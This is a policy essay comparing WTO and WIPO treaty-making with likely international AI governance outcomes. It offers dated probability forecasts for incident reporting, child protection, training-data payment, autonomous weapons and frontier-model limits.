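Some members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) began talks on electronic commerce in 2019 without waiting for the rest. They have an agreement with 67 participants, and Switzerland is holding a consultation on it until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler 2026, *WTO*). The participants wanted the WTO to recognise the agreement as part of its rules, which requires a consensus of all members, including those outside the agreement.

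The United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan have questioned the WTO status of an e-commerce deal, while Singapore and China have defended its interim arrangements, according to *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) on Trade β Blog, a specialist site on the WTO. In October the United States argued that the WTO's director-general had no authority to act as depositary, the official who keeps the treaty documents, and the EU disagreed, according to *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) on the same site. India has proposed safeguards for agreements of this kind, but *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) doubts that this means its resistance is softening.

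The participants avoided the veto while they were writing the rules but faced it when they asked the WTO to approve them. They can still apply the agreement among themselves, but without the WTO's recognition they may not be able to use its dispute settlement system, which is much of what makes WTO rules effective.

### The small union that outvoted nobody

WIPO has also let a smaller group make a treaty. The Lisbon Agreement of 1958 protects appellations of origin, which are place names for products whose qualities come from that place. The Lisbon union had only 28 members in 2015, when they met in Geneva to revise the agreement and extend it to geographical indications, a wider category of place names.

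The United States, Australia, Japan and other countries outside the union asked to take part as equals. The union's members let them speak but not vote, and adopted the revision on 20 May 2015 after about six years of work. American food producers worried about losing the right to sell cheeses under names such as "feta" in countries that joined. The United States questioned the legitimacy of the result and later objected to WIPO covering the union's deficits from general income.

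The revised treaty came into force in February 2020, after the EU joined. It did so faster than any of the contested treaties in the table except the one for blind readers. The revised treaty's negotiators already agreed on the principle of protecting these names, and the countries that disagreed had no vote.

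## What the record predicts for AI rules

WIPO members have usually concluded treaties when no politically influential group expected to lose much money and reluctant governments could stay out with little consequence. This pattern suggests that governments will agree fairly quickly on some AI rules and take a very long time to agree on others. The forecasts here are inferences from a small number of negotiations, and the percentages are judgements, although one starts from a calculation.

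| Rules | Likely form | Likely forum | Main blockers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, technical signals | Standards and nonbinding texts | G20, standards bodies | Disputes over what counts as technical | 1 to 4 years |
| Protection of children | UN resolution, later perhaps a treaty | UN General Assembly, Council of Europe | Platform companies, disputes over age checks | 1 to 3 years, or 5 to 10 for a treaty |
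| Payment for training data | Studies, then a voluntary guide | SCCR | United States, Japan, AI companies, older agenda items | About 5 years for a guide, 20 or more for a treaty |
| Limits on weapons and frontier models | Nonbinding text, or a treaty without the major powers | CCW or a breakaway group, G20 | United States, Russia, China | 2 to 4 years for a text, unknown for binding limits |

### Incident reports and technical signals

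If a faulty update made a company's chatbot give wrong drug doses to users in thirty countries, a procedural rule would settle whom the company must tell, how soon and in what form, but not what a chatbot may say about medicine. Such rules cost companies little, and governments with very different policies can usually accept them, as they did with common forms for patents and trademarks.

Britain's planned Manchester Compact asks developers to report incidents quickly, and the United States could probably endorse that part. In 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, the G20 took only weeks to endorse the OECD's AI principles.

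Some technical work needs no decision by governments. *WIPO's AIII Meeting* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that WIPO's AI Infrastructure Interchange identified three problems: missing data about who owns works, poor reporting of how AI systems use them, and corrections to scientific papers that never reach the systems trained on those papers.

But negotiators can disagree about what is technical. A shared technical signal that tells AI developers not to copy a publisher's books assumes that the publisher has the right to refuse. European law gives publishers that right for commercial data mining, while Japanese law mostly does not. The design treaty's list of permitted questions raised a similar problem, because it also determined whether an office could ask about traditional knowledge. A signal will probably win wide acceptance only if each country can decide its legal effect.

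### Protection of children

Children are the group most likely to get their own AI rules. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that António Guterres, at the opening of the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, said any future agreement must put safety first, especially children's safety. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from a New York University research centre, singles out child protection among the themes in the co-chairs' summary.

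The comparison with blind readers is close in some ways. Children are a clearly defined group, few governments want to oppose them openly, and no country can solve the whole problem alone. If a pupil in Chile uses an app hosted in another country to make sexual images of a classmate, Chile can punish the pupil but may be unable to enforce its laws against the company.

How far the rules go will probably depend on what they cost companies. A ban on apps that make sexual images of children would cost reputable companies almost nothing. Special rules for minors who use chatbots would cost much more, because a service would have to check every user's age. Negotiators dropped deaf people from the talks on a treaty for blind readers, probably to protect the film studios' main products. Negotiators on AI may well leave ordinary chatbots out of a text on children for the same reason.

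An existing treaty also covers part of the subject. The UN cybercrime convention of 2024 covers child sexual abuse material but lets countries limit the offence to images of existing people, so it may not apply to images of invented people. Governments could close that gap with a protocol, which would be easier than starting a new treaty.

### Payment for training data

A payment rule would transfer money from AI companies, most of the largest of which are American or Chinese, to authors and publishers elsewhere. Stalled WIPO talks have usually involved a similar transfer.

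The committee's agenda is another obstacle. The May 2026 session ended with a very similar agenda planned for the next one, and GRULAC regretted the "image this projects of WIPO and multilateralism", in the words of the International Publishers Association's *SCCR 48 blog day 5*.

The chance of a mandate to negotiate AI rules can be estimated from WIPO's record on other subjects. The General Assembly gave instructions for a text on broadcasting, exceptions and genetic resources after a combined 25 years of discussion. It has given none on digital copyright, artists' resale royalties or theatre directors' rights, which have been discussed for a combined 31 years. Three decisions in 56 years of discussion is about 5% a year, or roughly 10% over the 2027 and 2028 Assemblies. The forecast is half that, 5%, because no large developed economy has asked for negotiations.

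A voluntary guide like the one GRULAC wants is more likely than a treaty, perhaps around 2030, after members have considered the study on AI training. Binding rules may come sooner through trade agreements, where a government can offer market access in return for accepting them. But the stronger partner would choose the rule, and if that partner were the United States, the rule might protect free copying for AI training instead of requiring payment.

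### Weapons and frontier models

In 2028 the CCW's experts must choose whether to recommend a binding protocol on autonomous weapons or a nonbinding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The most likely outcome is that they agree on neither. Russia and the United States can block a protocol, and supporters of a treaty can block a text they consider too weak, as about fifty states did with the cluster munitions draft in 2011.

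Treaty supporters may then leave the CCW, as Canada and Norway did, although a request for more time would give hesitant governments another reason to wait.

Binding limits on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, look even harder to agree on. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a research paper for the London institute Chatham House, argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. It adds that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A nonbinding G20 text avoids both problems because nobody has to verify it.

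### Forecasts with dates

The next Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The meeting coincides with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Center on International Cooperation expects the co-chairs to seek "common understandings on priority areas". They could start with the divides in computing power, data and skills, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists as one of four areas where the 2026 co-chairs saw views converging.

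| Event | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| G20 members, including the United States, endorse a text asking AI developers to report serious incidents | 31 December 2027 | 60% |
| UN members agree on a text of common understandings through the Global Dialogue or the Compact review | 31 December 2027 | 60% |
| The SCCR makes digital copyright a standing agenda item | 31 December 2027 | 20% |
| WIPO's General Assembly tells the SCCR to negotiate a text on AI or digital royalties | End of the July 2028 Assembly | 5% |
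| Governments open talks on a binding instrument about children and AI, in the UN or the Council of Europe | 31 December 2028 | 15% |
| The CCW's experts recommend a binding protocol | 2028 meeting | 10% |
| The CCW's experts recommend a nonbinding text | 2028 meeting | 35% |
| The CCW's experts agree on neither, or ask for more time | 2028 meeting | 55% |
| Governments open treaty talks on autonomous weapons outside the CCW | 31 December 2029 | 40% |
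| The United States and China accept a binding limit on developing frontier models | 31 December 2030 | 10% |

The forecast on a standing agenda item also covers any decision at the SCCR session that ended on 4 December 2026. Events with a 20% chance sometimes happen, so one surprise would be weak evidence. But both a negotiating mandate at the SCCR by 2028 and a recommendation for a binding CCW protocol would be strong evidence that WIPO's history is a poor guide to AI.

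### Objections to the comparison

AI changes much faster than broadcasting did, which may put more pressure on governments to act than libraries or television stations ever did. UNESCO's two-year negotiation suggests that governments can move quickly, though its text was not binding. Rapid change can also lengthen a deadlock by making drafts obsolete. Broadcasting negotiators argued about webcasting in 2004 and catch-up services in 2022, and each new technology reopened the question of what the treaty covered. If an AI treaty defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them, a later model could reach the same ability with less computing power and fall outside the treaty.

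The 19 articles on performers' rights that delegates settled in 2000 were still usable in 2012, after online video had spread around the world, because they described rights rather than equipment. AI negotiators could likewise put general duties in the treaty and technical thresholds in an annex that members can change more easily. The Council of Europe's AI treaty already relies on general principles, but partly for that reason it requires little.

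Another objection is that a few countries and companies hold the most advanced technology, so a deal may need only a handful of parties. Talks with fewer parties tend to finish sooner, and the United States and China could settle more between themselves than 193 states could in Geneva. However, these countries and companies also have the most to lose from limits on the technology, and the rich countries in Group B+ could not agree on patent law even when they negotiated without developing countries.

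The companies' resources also make enforcement harder. Wilkinson and colleagues cite industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026. They say the £100 million Britain gave its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, over two years is less than major private laboratories spend in a week. AI regulators also depend on developers for much of what they know, whereas governments at WIPO could understand a braille library without asking publishers for secret information.

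Security rivalry is the most serious problem with the comparison, because WIPO negotiators rarely worry that a treaty will weaken their armies. WIPO's record is therefore a reasonable guide to rules on training data but a poor one to rules on frontier models, which will probably be harder to agree on than the record suggests. The CCW is a closer comparison, but it deals with weapons that many states can build. Rivals have still reached binding agreements on dangerous technology, including nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. Those worked partly because each side could count the other's missiles by satellite, but satellites can't show what an AI model can do.

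### A crisis as the route to agreement

A disaster could also unblock talks that would otherwise continue for decades, as Wilkinson and colleagues argue. They think binding coordination on advanced AI is close to impossible now and may become feasible only when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. A crisis can speed up decisions and weaken vetoes, but only for a limited time. They propose preparing for a crisis without hoping for one, and call their approach "explicitly second-best".

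The comparison covers three crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, and regulators understood how the damage spread. Finance ministries and central banks already had the power to act. Governments turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on the Basel III rules for bank capital. Developing countries had little say in the rules.

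The WannaCry attack of May 2017 locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. A security researcher stopped it by registering a web domain. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority or a plan ready.

COVID-19 was severe enough that it should have forced governments to cooperate, but they disputed its origin, blamed one another and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues treat it as the failure that AI planners must avoid. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules when its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers alike, the public trusts the experts, and institutions for coordination already exist.

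An AI disaster could easily fail to meet most of these conditions. If an AI system helped shut down a power grid, investigators might need months to learn whether the cause was a fault, an attacker or the model, and governments might suspect a company from a rival country. The country that suffered least might see an advantage in continuing as before.

The historical cases also suggest that a crisis would speed up reporting duties much more than limits on an industry or payments between countries. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments adopted a treaty requiring countries to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders. They moved so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on such reports the year before. A treaty on the safety of nuclear plants themselves followed only in 1994. Countries adopted the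 Basel III banking rules through their own laws instead of a treaty. COVID-19 led to a pandemic agreement, but its annex on sharing pathogens and benefits is still unfinished.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties before an emergency. Governments would settle the scope, main duties and methods of enforcement, and divide the text into modules to suit different emergencies. They would also agree on "red lines", risks serious enough to trigger a response, and give national AI institutes a formal role in emergencies. Their example of a prepared text is an amendment on refrigerant gases that the United States had helped draft years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016. The example shows the value of drafting early, but no sudden disaster prompted that deal, so it doesn't show that a crisis helps governments reach agreement.

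WIPO's record supports the advice on drafting. Ian Goss's text on genetic resources was ready when unrelated votes on Ukraine changed the politics of the General Assembly in July 2022. If a crisis plainly harmed both the United States and China, the chance of a binding limit on frontier models might rise from 10% to perhaps a third, depending largely on whether negotiators already had a draft.

### Other forecasts from precedent

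Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other international regimes to compare one central AI organisation with many separate ones. A central body could be more efficient and have more political weight, but it could also be slow and brittle, and strict rules might keep countries from joining. They warned that locking in an inadequate structure could be worse than fragmentation, which they expected to persist for the time being. Six years later, governance is still fragmented. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is meant to complement other forums and leaves out military AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

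Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and colleagues (2024) similarly argued in *Global AI governance* that rivalry between states, weak institutions and disagreement over priorities made ambitious new bodies unrealistic. They recommended strengthening existing ones.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more ambitious plan that uses trade. An organisation modelled partly on international aviation and shipping bodies would certify whether countries enforce agreed AI standards, and members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. This would give reluctant governments a reason to join, much as access to rich countries' markets did with TRIPS. But starting the plan would require the support of countries with large markets, and the United States has the largest.

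Few forecasts of an AI treaty seem to include a date. Wilkinson and colleagues come close when they write that global, binding action to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis is "decades away at best". That is a little more pessimistic than a 10% chance of a narrower deal between two countries by 2030, but consistent with the record of consensus talks.

### What negotiators could change

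A narrower mandate helps most when it leaves the group with the most to lose unaffected, as when delegates confined the treaty for blind readers to books and similar works. The 2004 proposal to limit patent talks to four topics failed because it dropped the topics developing countries wanted and kept the ones they feared. For AI training, the SCCR could begin with a rule that developers disclose which collections of works they used. This would help small publishers and let each country decide whether to require payment. Developers would still object, because training data is a trade secret and a list of sources could invite lawsuits.

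Voting is already available at WIPO, and the threat of it helped in 2022. A new AI forum could copy the cybercrime talks and keep a two-thirds vote in reserve, whereas the CCW's parties would have to agree by consensus to allow voting. A reserve vote would suit a treaty on children, which would be useful even if some states stayed out. It would do much less for a treaty on frontier models, since outvoting the United States or China would not bind either country.

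Sunset dates would free time for new subjects, because a stalled item would lapse unless members voted to renew it. But a strict 15-year limit would have ended the talks that led to three of WIPO's four contested treaties. A better rule would move an item with no agreed text after ten years to one session in every three. Broadcasting would then take far less of the SCCR's time, and members could return it to the regular schedule if the United States and Europe settled their differences. The African Group would probably oppose this rule unless copyright exceptions kept their place on the agenda, because the group would otherwise lose its leverage.

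Negotiating subjects on separate tracks lets the easiest finish first, as access for blind readers did, but it can leave the rest stalled. AI negotiators will have to decide whether to separate safety rules, which concern richer countries more, from access to computing power and training, which most developing countries want. Separating them would probably produce a safety text sooner, but developing countries would have good reason to refuse, having seen the talks on libraries stall. A package like the one of 2022, with a date for a conference on each subject, would give them some assurance if rich countries were willing to pay for the computing power.
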